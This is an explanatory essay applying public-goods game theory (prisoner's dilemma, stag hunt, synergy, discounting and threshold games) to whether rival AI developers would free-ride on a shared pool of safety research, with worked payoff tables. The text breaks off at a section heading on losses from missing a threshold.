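# Shared AI safety research and free-riding: do increasing returns solve the problem?

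## Why would AI developers free-ride on each other's safety research?

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, prevent their misuse, and find out in time whether a system is dangerous. Much of this work happens inside frontier developers, the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies compete for customers, chips and staff, but they share many safety problems because their models are similar. A technique that makes one company's model more honest may well work on a rival's after some adaptation. The companies could therefore create a common pool of safety research, evaluation tools or safety data that several developers contribute to and all can use.

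Research results are the most familiar contribution to such a pool. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare samples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that firms have refined the method extensively since then and that it remains central to frontier systems. Evaluation infrastructure means tests of what a model can and will do, and the software that runs them. Also in 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues released simple simulated environments for checking whether AI agents behave safely. They suggested that later versions could serve as a benchmark, a point that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) take up in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A safety dataset might be a record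 of incidents and near misses, which Felstead (2025) lists in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* among the things rival labs could usefully disclose to each other.

Safety methods, tests and incident records differ in how easily a developer can withhold them. Rivals can read and build on any published method. It is easier to restrict access to tests and incident records, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several frontier developers, already has an arrangement for its members to share safety information with each other.

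### Public goods and free-riding

In economics, a public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) sorts goods by these two properties. Ocean fish are a common good because it is hard to stop people from catching them, but each catch leaves fewer for others. An academic journal is a club good because one person's reading leaves no less for others, but the publisher can require a subscription. A stable climate has both properties, so it is a public good. By the same criteria, a published training method is a public good, while a test suite that a group shares only among its members is a club good. Pure cases are rare. Even air qualifies only approximately, because breathing uses up oxygen (Archetti and Scheuring, 2011, *Game theory of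 public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*).

The computing power, money and skilled researchers that go into the shared pool of safety research, however, are private goods. An engineer who spends a week on a shared test suite can't spend that week on the company's next product. The contributing company gives up these resources, but every company benefits, so companies can free-ride by using the pool without contributing to it. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in safety because each knows it can benefit from what the others spend.

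Trout's account is narrower and probably closer to the truth. Companies have a commercial incentive to do a good deal of safety work. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, for example, so a company that fixes this wins business and has reason to pay for the research whatever its rivals do. Work on rare catastrophes brings no such reward. If that work is also exploratory, it costs a lot up front and the results leak to competitors, so Trout strongly suspects that companies undersupply what is "essentially a public good". The evidence that companies neglect such risks is indirect. It consists of press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. All of this is consistent with free-riding, but also with companies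 merely being in a hurry.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases in which people should contribute a resource from cases in which they should restrain themselves, as with pollution. Pooling safety research is a case of contributing, but much of the writing on AI and collective action is about restraint, such as agreeing to release models more slowly.

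### A game for five developers

Suppose five developers each decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to contribute one piece of research to an open pool. Each contribution takes 3 units of value from the developer who makes it and gives 2 units to every developer, including the contributor.

| Other developers who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
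| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 |

In every row, the contributor ends up 1 worse off than the free-rider, because its own contribution gains it 2 but costs it 3. What the others do changes both payoffs by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. A developer that cares only about its own payoff will therefore free-ride. If all five do, each gets 0, whereas each would have got 7 (10 minus the cost of 3) if all five had contributed.

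A developer that withholds its contribution gains 1 but leaves each of the other four worse off by 2, so the group has a net loss of 7.

Economists call this the linear public goods game, "linear" because each contribution adds the same amount as the one before. *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual laboratory version, in which participants put money into a common pot and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all of them, including those who gave nothing. If *b* is the total benefit of one contribution, *N* the number of players and *c* the cost of contributing, the dilemma exists whenever *b*/*N* < *c* < *b*, because a contribution then benefits the group by more than it costs but leaves the contributor worse off. In the example, *b* is 10, *N* is 5 and *c* is 3, so 2 < 3 < 10. If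 *b*/*N* rose above 3, each player would gain by contributing and the dilemma would disappear.

Unlike a pot of money, research isn't diluted when more developers share it. A sixth developer using the same results would raise the total benefit of a contribution from 10 to 12. The group would then gain more from cooperation, but no single developer would have a stronger reason to contribute.

### Three games for two players

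The five-developer game is a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best known of three two-player games that cover most of the argument about pooled research. Game theorists define each game by how a player ranks four outcomes. *R* is the payoff to each player when both contribute, and *P* is the payoff when neither does. When only one contributes, that player gets *S* and the free-rider gets *T*. In the following illustration, contributing always lowers a player's own payoff by 3, and the games differ only in how much one or two contributions are worth to each player.

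| Game | Worth of one contribution | Worth of two | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by free-riding, whatever the other does. Both therefore free-ride and get a payoff of 0, although each would have got 1 if both had contributed.

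The snowdrift game is named for two drivers stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but a driver who expects no help is better off digging than staying stuck. Some of the work therefore gets done, and the conflict is over who does it.

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters who need each other to bring down a stag. Each hunter should stay at the post if he trusts the others to stay, and leave if he expects them to wander off. "All contribute" and "none contribute" are therefore both stable, and everyone prefers the former. This is a coordination problem, because players who are sure the others will contribute have no wish to free-ride.

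In a fourth ranking, *R* > *T* > *S* > *P*, a developer does better by contributing, whatever the others do. Trout's example of invented facts comes close to this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points to similar cases, in which developers would find it in their own interest to share research and information widely. Where such cases exist, self-interest alone can explain why companies share.

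### AI safety as a collective action problem

Among the works cited here, the first careful treatment of AI companies in these terms came from Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI. They argued that competition could push companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. A company that cuts its testing gets to market sooner, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and all finish in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. They call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting.

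Their analysis starts from a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to the other's cooperating. In the notation of the table, the company should cooperate if

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*.

Five factors therefore favour cooperation. High trust means a high *p*, shared upside raises *R*, and low exposure keeps *S* from being too low. Low advantage means a small *T*, so a developer gains little by exploiting a partner. Shared downside means a low *P*, so mutual defection is bad for everyone.

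Putting the illustrative numbers into the inequality shows why Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, a player should contribute if *p* exceeds one half. If a lone contributor lost only 1 instead of 2, a probability above one third would be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the inequality reduces to 2*p* − 1 > 2*p*, which no probability satisfies. Reassuring players that others will contribute can therefore be enough to solve a stag hunt, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change. Repeated interaction can partly change them, because a player who defects now may be worse off in later rounds.

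In this paper, "cooperation" means that a company keeps up its own testing and caution while others race, not that companies pool their research. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. It also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which the three researchers do not believe but adopt as a worst case. The paper later proposes shared research, benchmarks and datasets as one of four remedies, because working together should build trust and make caution less costly. It does not address who would pay for the shared work and who would merely use it. It comes closest in listing the advantages of entering a market late, which include the chance to free-ride on the front-runner's research and development.

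In a March 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist and colleagues come closer to describing shared safety research. They treat safety itself as the underlying public good, because a world without AI disasters benefits everyone. Research, tests and standards are means to that end, and a company or a state can withhold some of them. They also argue that the public-good label could backfire, because a company that expects to pay for research and then have to give away the results may do less of it.

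Such descriptions are now fairly common. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a 2026 review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found that roughly 14 to 16 percent of the papers in each of its categories discussed race incentives as a collective action problem. These papers largely agreed that competition undermines precautions, and differed mainly on whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. This work is again about racing, and is of little help to a developer deciding whether to pay for a shared test suite.

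That decision depends heavily on the five-developer game's assumption that the fifth contribution is worth exactly as much as the first. Archetti and Scheuring, who reviewed public goods in biology from bacterial enzymes to cooperative hunting, knew of no case outside artificial laboratory experiments in which benefits rise linearly with contributions. Blomquist and colleagues describe safety efforts that combine in different ways. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, might need only one successful team, after which everyone could use the result. Basic precautions may be only as good as those of the most careless developer. Other work, such as common standards for safety assessment, may need many participants before it achieves much.

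In the two-player table, the cost of contributing is always 3, but changing the value of one and two contributions is enough to turn a game in which free-riding is always the better choice into one in which it is better only if the other player free-rides too. Game theorists call it synergy when each contribution adds more than the one before, and discounting when it adds less. How does the incentive to free-ride change if contributions to a safety pool do not simply add up?

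## What do increasing returns do to the incentive to contribute?

Hauert and colleagues capture both synergy and discounting in a single number, *w*. Each contribution is worth *w* times as much as the one before, so *w* is above 1 under synergy, below 1 under discounting and equal to 1 in the linear game. ("Discounting" here has nothing to do with valuing the future less than the present.)

Suppose that *k* of the *N* players contribute. Each free-rider then gets

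P_D(*k*) = (*b*/*N*)(1 + *w* + *w*² + … + *w*^(*k*−1)),

and each contributor gets the same minus the cost:

P_C(*k*) = P_D(*k*) − *c*.

The letters D and C stand for "defect" and "cooperate", and *b* is now the total benefit of the first contribution only.

The idea comes from biology, where both kinds of return occur. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that breaks down their surroundings into food. The first cell to secrete it may save the group from starvation, while later ones add food that the cells can hardly take in. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014), in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, cite measurements in which yeast growth rises less than proportionally with the sugar the enzyme releases. They also cite a case of synergy in Salmonella bacteria, which provoke gut inflammation that drives out their competitors. The inflammation grows more than proportionally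 with the virulence factor the bacteria produce.

### Five developers with synergy

Hauert and colleagues work through a case with *N* = 5, *b* = 10 and *c* = 3, as in the five-developer game above, but with *w* = 4/3. Successive contributions then add 2, 2.67, 3.56, 4.74 and 6.32 to each player's payoff, instead of 2 every time. The table applies their numbers to five developers as an illustration.

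| Other developers who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.22 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 9.96 | 8.22 |
| 4 | 16.28 | 12.96 |

A developer gains by contributing once at least two others contribute. If every developer is contributing and one stops, it saves its cost of 3 but loses the 6.32 it gained from its own contribution, so its payoff falls from 16.28 to 12.96. In the linear game, stopping would have raised its payoff by 1.

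The full pool can survive two departures. Each of the three remaining developers still has two partners and does better by staying, and the two that left would gain by coming back. If a third leaves, the last two get 1.67 each but could get 2 by quitting, so the pool empties.

However, an empty pool is also stable, because the first developer to contribute would spend 3 on research that is worth 2 to it. A fifth contribution would be worth 6.32, but that gives no developer a reason to go first if nobody expects the second, third and fourth.

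With *w* = 3/4 and everything else the same, successive contributions add 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 and 0.63. None of these covers the cost of contributing, so free-riding is the better choice whatever the others do. Yet if all five contributed, each would get 3.10, compared with 0 if none did.

### Two tests and four regimes

The value of one's own contribution either rises steadily or falls steadily as the number of other contributors grows, so it can cross the cost of contributing only once. We can therefore tell what happens by comparing value with cost in just two cases, when no one else contributes and when everyone else does. Biologists call these comparisons invasion tests because they show whether a rare type can spread in a population of the other type.

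- In an empty pool, a lone contributor gets P_C(1) = *b*/*N* − *c*, and would get P_D(0) = 0 by free-riding. Contributing can start if *b*/*N* > *c*.
- In a full pool, a contributor gets P_C(*N*), and would get P_D(*N* − 1) by leaving. Free-riding can start if the last contribution is worth less than it costs, that is, if (*b*/*N*)*w*^(*N*−1) < *c*.

Both tests depend on the ratio *cN*/*b*, the cost of a contribution divided by what a lone contributor gets back from it. Comparing this ratio with 1 and with *w*^(*N*−1) gives four regimes. The examples in the last column come from Hauert and colleagues and all use *N* = 5 and *b* = 10.

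| Condition | Outcome | Two-player counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cN*/*b* > 1 and *cN*/*b* > *w*^(*N*−1) | Everyone free-rides | Prisoner's dilemma | *c* = 3, *w* = 3/4 |
| 1 > *cN*/*b* > *w*^(*N*−1) | Contributors and free-riders coexist | Snowdrift game | *c* = 1, *w* = 3/4 |
| *w*^(*N*−1) > *cN*/*b* > 1 | All contribute or none do | Stag hunt | *c* = 3, *w* = 4/3 |
| *cN*/*b* < 1 and *cN*/*b* < *w*^(*N*−1) | Everyone contributes | *R* > *T* > *S* > *P* | *c* = 1, *w* = 4/3 |

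Contributors and free-riders can coexist only if returns are discounted. When a contribution costs only 1 and *w* is 3/4, the first three contributions are worth making, but the fourth would return only 0.84 to its contributor. Three developers therefore contribute and get 3.63 each, while the other two free-ride and get 4.63 each. If all five contributed, each would get 5.10, so the dilemma persists in a milder form. Hauert and colleagues suspect that yeast is in this position, because an experiment found that cells gained from not producing the enzyme only when a substantial fraction of the others produced it.

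In the regime where everyone contributes, a free-rider would still end up ahead of the contributors in its group by the cost *c*. But it would get a higher payoff by contributing, so a company that cares about its own payoff would contribute, though one that cares about its lead over rivals might not.

### The tipping point

Five named developers can count each other. Hauert and colleagues mostly analyse something different, an infinitely large population whose members meet in random groups of *N*. Let *x* be the share of contributors in that population, and let f_C and f_D be the average payoffs of contributors and free-riders. The share changes according to the replicator equation,

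d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(f_C − f_D).

Contributing becomes more common when contributors do better on average than free-riders, and less common when they do worse. The equation can describe organisms that reproduce according to their payoffs, or people who copy those who are doing well.

When *j* other members of the group contribute, one's own contribution adds (*b*/*N*)*w*^*j* to one's payoff. Averaged over all the random groups, the difference between contributing and free-riding comes to

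f_C − f_D = (*b*/*N*)(1 − *x* + *wx*)^(*N*−1) − *c*.

The two strategies do equally well when this is zero, which happens at

*x*∗ = [1 − (*cN*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1))] / (1 − *w*).

In the example with synergy, *cN*/*b* is 1.5, its fourth root is about 1.107, and *x*∗ is about 0.32. This share is a tipping point, so contributing spreads to everyone if more than about 32 percent of the population contributes and dies out if fewer do. For two players, the formula gives one half, as found earlier for the stag hunt. In the coexistence regime, the population settles at the share given by the same formula, which is 0.64 when *c* = 1 and *w* = 3/4.

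The tipping point also applies to a single group of five. A developer who believes that each of the other four will contribute with probability *x*, independently of the rest, should contribute if *x* is above 0.32. At exactly that probability, there is a 62 percent chance that fewer than two others contribute, in which case the developer would have done better to free-ride. The 38 percent chance that at least two others contribute makes up for this, because the average gain from contributing is then larger than the average loss when fewer do. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent.

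### Why an empty pool stays empty

The first contribution has nothing to build on, so it is worth *b*/*N* to its contributor regardless of *w*, the strength of the synergy. If *b*/*N* is less than the cost of contributing, "none contribute" remains stable for every value of *w*. Synergy can also make "all contribute" stable, which turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. The problem disappears completely only when *b*/*N* exceeds the cost, and contributing would then be the better choice in the linear game too.

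Increasing returns can also be too weak to achieve even this. With *N* = 5, *b* = 10 and *c* = 3, the last contribution covers its cost only if *w* is above about 1.107. At *w* = 1.1, successive contributions give each member a further 2, 2.2, 2.42, 2.66 and 2.93. These gains are all below the cost of 3, so free-riding is always the best choice.

In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) restate the regimes in terms of the benefit-to-cost ratio, *b*/*c*. Everyone contributing is stable when *b*/*c* is above *N*/*w*^(*N*−1), and no one contributing is stable when it is below *N*. With five players and *w* = 4/3, these limits are 1.58 and 5. As *b*/*c* rises, the share of contributors grows gradually under discounting but jumps under synergy.

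If none of the five developers were contributing, the cost of a contribution would have to fall from 3 to below 2 before any of them started. If all five were contributing, they would continue until the cost rose above 6.32. A subsidy that got all five to contribute could therefore end without causing them to stop.

Hauert and colleagues conclude that synergy generally favours cooperation more than discounting does. Their comparison keeps *b* fixed, however, so a higher *w* also makes the whole pool more valuable, which explains some of synergy's advantage. A full pool is worth 19.28 to each developer when *w* is 4/3, 10 in the linear game and 6.10 when *w* is 3/4.

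To separate the two effects, suppose a full pool is always worth 10 to each developer and only the order of the gains differs. With *w* = 4/3, successive contributions then add 1.04, 1.38, 1.84, 2.46 and 3.28. Only the last exceeds the cost of 3, so a developer should contribute only if all four others do, and the tipping point rises from 0.32 to 0.91. With *w* = 3/4, the same gains come in reverse order. The first contribution is worth 3.28, so one developer would contribute alone and the other four would free-ride.

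The effect of increasing returns on a safety pool therefore depends on what the term means. If it means that pooling creates value that separate efforts could not, a full pool becomes more likely. If it only means that the value comes late, the pool becomes harder to start and little easier to sustain.

### Does a larger group make free-riding worse?

Hauert and colleagues divide the benefit *b* by *N*, as if each additional player took a share of it. They conclude from this that larger groups generally favour defection. This is true of the first contribution, because its value to the contributor, *b*/*N*, shrinks as the group grows.

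The last contribution behaves differently under synergy. It is worth (*b*/*N*)*w*^(*N*−1), and in a large enough group the growth in *w*^(*N*−1) outweighs the division by *N*. At *w* = 1.1, for example, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 3, a full pool is unstable in groups of 5 to 19 and stable in groups of 20 or more. Large groups with synergy therefore end up with two stable states. (One sentence in the manuscript of Hauert and colleagues has this the wrong way round and puts the two stable states below a critical group size. Their own inequalities put them above it.)

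Sharing research does not dilute it, so a safety pool is better described by assuming that the first contribution is worth 2 to each developer, however many developers there are. Under this assumption, *b* grows with *N*. The table compares the two assumptions for *c* = 3 and *w* = 4/3. "Others needed" is the smallest number of other contributors at which a developer gains by contributing.

| Developers | Tipping point, benefit divided | Others needed | Tipping point, benefit not divided | Others needed |
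|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None: contributing always pays | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 4 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.06 | 2 |

When the benefit is divided, the tipping point rises and then falls as the group grows, while the number of contributors who must already be in place keeps rising. When the benefit is not divided, two contributors are enough to make joining worthwhile for another, whatever the group's size. A newcomer to the group then makes a full pool more valuable without making it harder to reach. But, as in the linear game, this gives the first contributor no more incentive to contribute.

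The lower rows of the table call for much caution. If each contribution is worth a third more than the one before, the twentieth is worth 473 to every developer, compared with 2 for the first. It is hard to imagine a research pool that keeps growing in value like that. If the gains stop once enough players have contributed, a larger group can again be a drawback. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows that the best outcome in which everyone follows the same strategy then gets worse as the group grows.

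### When free-riders get less from the pool

So far a free-rider has drawn exactly as much from the pool as a contributor. Hauert and colleagues relax this by giving free-riders a factor of their own, *v*, so that

P_D(*k*) = (*b*/*N*)(1 + *v* + *v*² + … + *v*^(*k*−1)),

while contributors keep *w*. They have in mind organisms that differ in how efficiently they use a common resource. For developers, *v* might be lower than *w* if a company that does no safety research of its own has trouble applying what others publish. It might be higher if the company has kept its best engineers free to build the results into products.

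If *w* is 4/3 and *v* is 1, the payoff of a developer that leaves a full pool of five falls from 16.28 to 8 instead of to 12.96. If *v* is 1.7, free-riding is again the better choice in every row of the table. The position of a lone contributor does not change in either case, because both factors take effect only from the second contribution.

Different factors can also produce more complicated outcomes. In one of the three-player cases Hauert and colleagues study, the population can settle either with everyone contributing or with only a minority doing so. They thought that up to *N* − 1 mixed states could exist in general. In *Rewarding cooperation in social dilemmas* (2007), Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues proved that there are at most two.

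Peña and colleagues separate two questions that *w* and *v* combine, how fast the benefits grow and who receives them. A contribution may help the whole group, only those who did not contribute (as when sterile worker bees help a queen to reproduce), or only those who did (as when a successful hunt feeds the hunters). Most of their paper concerns relatives, which has no obvious counterpart among companies, but the classification is useful here. The members-only test suite mentioned earlier is more like the hunt.

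Excluding free-riders can have much the same effect as synergy. In the linear game, a developer with one partner gets 1 by contributing. If free-riders get nothing from the pool, contributing is better than staying out, and "all contribute" becomes stable without increasing returns. In the game with *w* = 4/3, the same rule reduces the number of partners needed from two to one. A lone contributor still loses 1 in both games, so the empty pool remains stable.

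### Returns that are uncertain or change

Developers would not know *w* in advance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, illustrate this kind of uncertainty with basketball teams that sign several stars. The Miami Heat won two championships that way, while other such teams won none. In the paper's model, each group has synergy (*w* = 1 + δ) with probability *p* and discounting (*w* = 1 − δ) otherwise.

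If the five developers face equal odds of synergy (*w* = 4/3) and discounting (*w* = 2/3), the fifth contribution is worth 3.36 on average, so a full pool is still just stable. But the tipping point rises from 0.32 to 0.86. Synergy affects the average more than discounting does because synergistic gains grow without limit as contributors are added, while the total under discounting approaches a ceiling. Zhu and colleagues find that a larger δ can therefore help cooperation even when synergy is less likely than discounting. This again depends on gains that keep compounding.

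Uncertainty does not change the first contributor's incentive. When no one contributes (*x* = 0), *p* and δ drop out of Zhu and colleagues' equation, and "none contribute" is stable whenever a lone contributor would be worse off for contributing.

In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), discounting becomes more likely as contributors become more common, for example because resources run short, and synergy becomes more likely as they become rare. Depending on how strongly and how fast these odds respond, the share of contributors can settle or cycle. In a cycle, a growing pool lowers the value of further contributions, so contributors drop out, which makes contributing attractive again. Something similar could happen to a safety pool if early contributors took the most productive problems, but the model is not evidence that they do.

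### Who interacts with whom

The replicator equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. That is probably a reasonable approximation for a few frontier developers who can all read each other's publications. It fits less well if most sharing happens within small groups of partners.

In two-player games, local interaction often helps cooperation because contributors form clusters and mostly benefit each other. Hauert's *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (2006) simulated the games with *w* on a grid where each player interacts only with its eight nearest neighbours. In the regime with two stable states, cooperation took over from a much smaller starting share than in a fully mixed population. Some contributors also survived in part of the prisoner's dilemma regime. But in the coexistence regime, the grid often reduced the number of contributors.

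Li, Wu and Wang (2013), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone*, reached a less favourable result by starting from a single contributor in a large population. They calculated how high *b*/*c* must be for contributing to take over more often than it would by chance. In the linear game, the requirement rises steadily with the number of neighbours. With weak synergy (*w* = 1.05), it rises and then falls, so it is highest at a moderate number of neighbours. When there are few neighbours, the group is too small for the synergy to build up, and nearby free-riders profit from the contributor's work. The compounding gains outweigh these disadvantages when there are many neighbours.

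The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hauert started with half the players contributing, whereas Li and colleagues started with only one contributor, where synergy helps least. Their model also puts a player and all its neighbours into one group and divides the benefit among them, so more neighbours mean smaller shares. This is also why the tipping points in the table above rise and then fall. Some of the disadvantage might disappear for research that sharing does not dilute. In the fully mixed game, contributors and free-riders can coexist only if *w* is below 1, so Li and colleagues' suggestion that weak synergy allows coexistence cannot be right for that game.

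Zhu and colleagues found that the effect of local interaction depends on how common synergy is. In simulations with 10,000 players in groups of five, a network did worse than full mixing when 20 or 30 percent of groups had synergy, and better when more groups had it.

Companies may work in pairs on some problems and in larger groups on others. Llabrés and colleagues combined two-player games with discounting and three-player games with synergy. A fully mixed population could then settle either at full cooperation or at a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders. Neither type of game alone produces this pair of possible outcomes. They also simulated networks in which a few players take part in far more games than the rest, with 5 percent of players contributing at the start. Cooperation took over at a much lower ratio of benefit to cost when those contributors were the best-connected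 players than when they were the least connected.

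## What changes when nothing is gained below a threshold?

A pool may have no value until it has a certain number of contributors, and then jump to its full value. A database of near misses might work like this if no pattern emerged until at least three companies had added their incidents.

Economists call this a discrete or threshold public good. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed the standard version in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*. Each player decides whether to make a fixed contribution without knowing what the others will do. If enough players contribute, everyone gets the benefit, including those who gave nothing. If too few do, nobody gets anything and the contributors lose what they put in. The players all know the threshold in advance, but real developers probably would not.

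A player is pivotal if the group would miss the threshold without that player's contribution. In this game, players gain from contributing only if they are pivotal.

### Three contributors out of five

As an illustration, suppose a contribution costs 3, and each of five developers gets 10 if at least three contribute.

| Other developers who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
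|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |

A developer gains by contributing only if exactly two others contribute. With fewer, the pool fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway.

If each developer either contributes or doesn't, there are two kinds of stable outcome, one where none contribute and one where exactly three do. With three contributors, a contributor who left would get 0 instead of 7, and an outsider who joined would get 7 instead of 10. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of players to contribute, which here is three. Unlike in the game with synergy, it is not stable for all five to contribute, because the fourth and fifth contributions add nothing.

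There are ten possible groups of three, and each developer prefers those that leave it out. The snowdrift game has the same conflict. A developer that convinced the others it would never contribute would get 10, as long as no more than one other developer did the same.

### Leaving it to chance

If the developers cannot settle who contributes, each may contribute with some probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly two of the other four contribute is then 6*p*²(1 − *p*)². Being pivotal is worth 10 and contributing costs 3, so a developer is indifferent between the two choices when

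6*p*²(1 − *p*)² = 0.3.

The solutions are about 0.34 and 0.66. Below 0.34, the pool fails so often that contributors do worse than free-riders, and contributions die out. Between the two values, contributors do better, so contributing becomes more common. Above 0.66, so many others contribute that free-riders do better again. The lower value is therefore a tipping point, and the upper one is stable.

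At the stable point, the group meets the threshold about 78 percent of the time, but exactly three developers contribute only a third of the time. In 22 percent of cases too few contribute, and those who do lose what they put in. In the other 45 percent, four or five contribute when three would have been enough. The average payoff is 5.85. If the group settles on which three will contribute, even those three get 7 each, so every developer would do better by agreeing to contribute than by leaving the matter to chance.

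The probability of being pivotal peaks at 0.375, when *p* is one half. If a contribution cost more than 3.75, the stable mixture would disappear and contributing would die out from any starting point. An agreed group of three could still survive at any cost below 10, because each member would know it was pivotal.

Palfrey and Rosenthal also consider a rule that refunds contributions if the group misses the threshold. This removes the fear of paying for nothing, but not the temptation to let others pay. In the illustration, the stable probability of contributing rises only from 0.66 to 0.69, and the chance of success from 78 to 83 percent. "None contribute" remains an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a lone contributor gets its money back and is no worse off.

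### Partial and unanimous thresholds

In the next table, the cost stays at 3 and the benefit at 10, and only the threshold changes. The last two columns describe the stable outcome in which all developers contribute with the same probability.

| Threshold | Tipping point | Stable probability of contributing | Chance of success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.26 | 78% | 7.00 |
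| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 74% | 6.08 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 78% | 5.85 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 91% | 6.43 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1 | 100% | 7.00 |

If one contribution is enough, an empty pool is unstable, because any developer would rather give up 3 than go without 10. If two or more are needed, an empty pool is stable. A higher threshold makes contributing harder to establish but more common once it is established.

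With a threshold of five, a developer is pivotal only if all four others contribute. The condition becomes *p*⁴ = 0.3, and its only solution, about 0.74, is a tipping point. If all five contribute, nobody gains by leaving, because leaving cuts their payoff from 7 to 0. The developers therefore face a pure coordination problem, with no conflict over who contributes.

If every developer must contribute, a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing, whether the reason is distrust of the others, legal objections or lack of interest. A group that needs only three contributors out of five can still succeed if two refuse, so each developer has a reason to be one of those two.

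### More developers, same threshold

If ten developers could contribute and the pool still needed only three contributions, the chance of success at the stable point would fall from 78 to 48 percent and the average payoff from 5.85 to about 4. With twelve or more developers, the stable mixture disappears. This happens because each developer is less likely to be pivotal when more of them could make the third contribution. Dilution isn't the cause, since each developer still gets the full 10 if the pool succeeds.

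Nöldeke and Peña prove that larger groups do worse in this way at any fixed threshold above one, but the chance of success need not fall to zero. If a contribution cost 2.5 instead of 3, the chance of success would level off at about 49 percent as the group grew, even though each member's probability of contributing would shrink towards zero.

These results assume that the players cannot assign roles. Nöldeke and Peña note that this assumption fails when group members interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's past actions. Frontier developers know who the others are, so they might settle on three contributors regardless of how many other developers there were.

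### Benefits that keep growing past the threshold

A pool may need a minimum number of contributors and still improve as more join. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park, Namibia. Two lionesses attack a group of prey from either side and drive it towards one or two others lying in wait. This way of hunting needs at least three lionesses and works better with four.

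In their model, the benefit is zero below the threshold and proportional to the number of contributors at or above it. We can apply this to the linear game for five developers, where each contribution costs 3 and is worth 2 to every developer, by setting the threshold at three contributors. If exactly three contribute, each of them gets 3 and would get 0 by leaving. The two free-riders get 6 each and would get 5 by joining. A pool of three is therefore stable, although free-riding was always the better choice in the original game.

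The threshold makes the pool less valuable, because one or two contributions are now worth nothing. It still helps, because the third contributor now raises its own benefit by 6 instead of 2. The improvement is fragile if nobody knows who will contribute. In that case, the tipping point is 0.56 and the stable share is 0.64, and both disappear if the cost of contributing rises above about 3.02.

Pacheco and colleagues also find a case in which the threshold only does harm. If contributors each get back more from their own contribution than they put in, say 4 instead of 2, everyone contributes when there is no threshold. With a threshold of three, either everyone contributes or no one does.

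Their other main result concerns small populations. In one example, players form groups of ten with a threshold of five, and a player who contributes gains on net once the group has met the threshold. In a large population, either everyone ends up contributing or nobody does. But if the population is a single group of ten, contributing declines however many players contribute at first, because players copy those who do better, and free-riders always do better than the contributors in their own group.

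Five frontier developers are also a single group, so a pool of three would collapse in the same way if its members copied whichever rival was doing best instead of considering what they would get by leaving.

### When missing the threshold brings a loss

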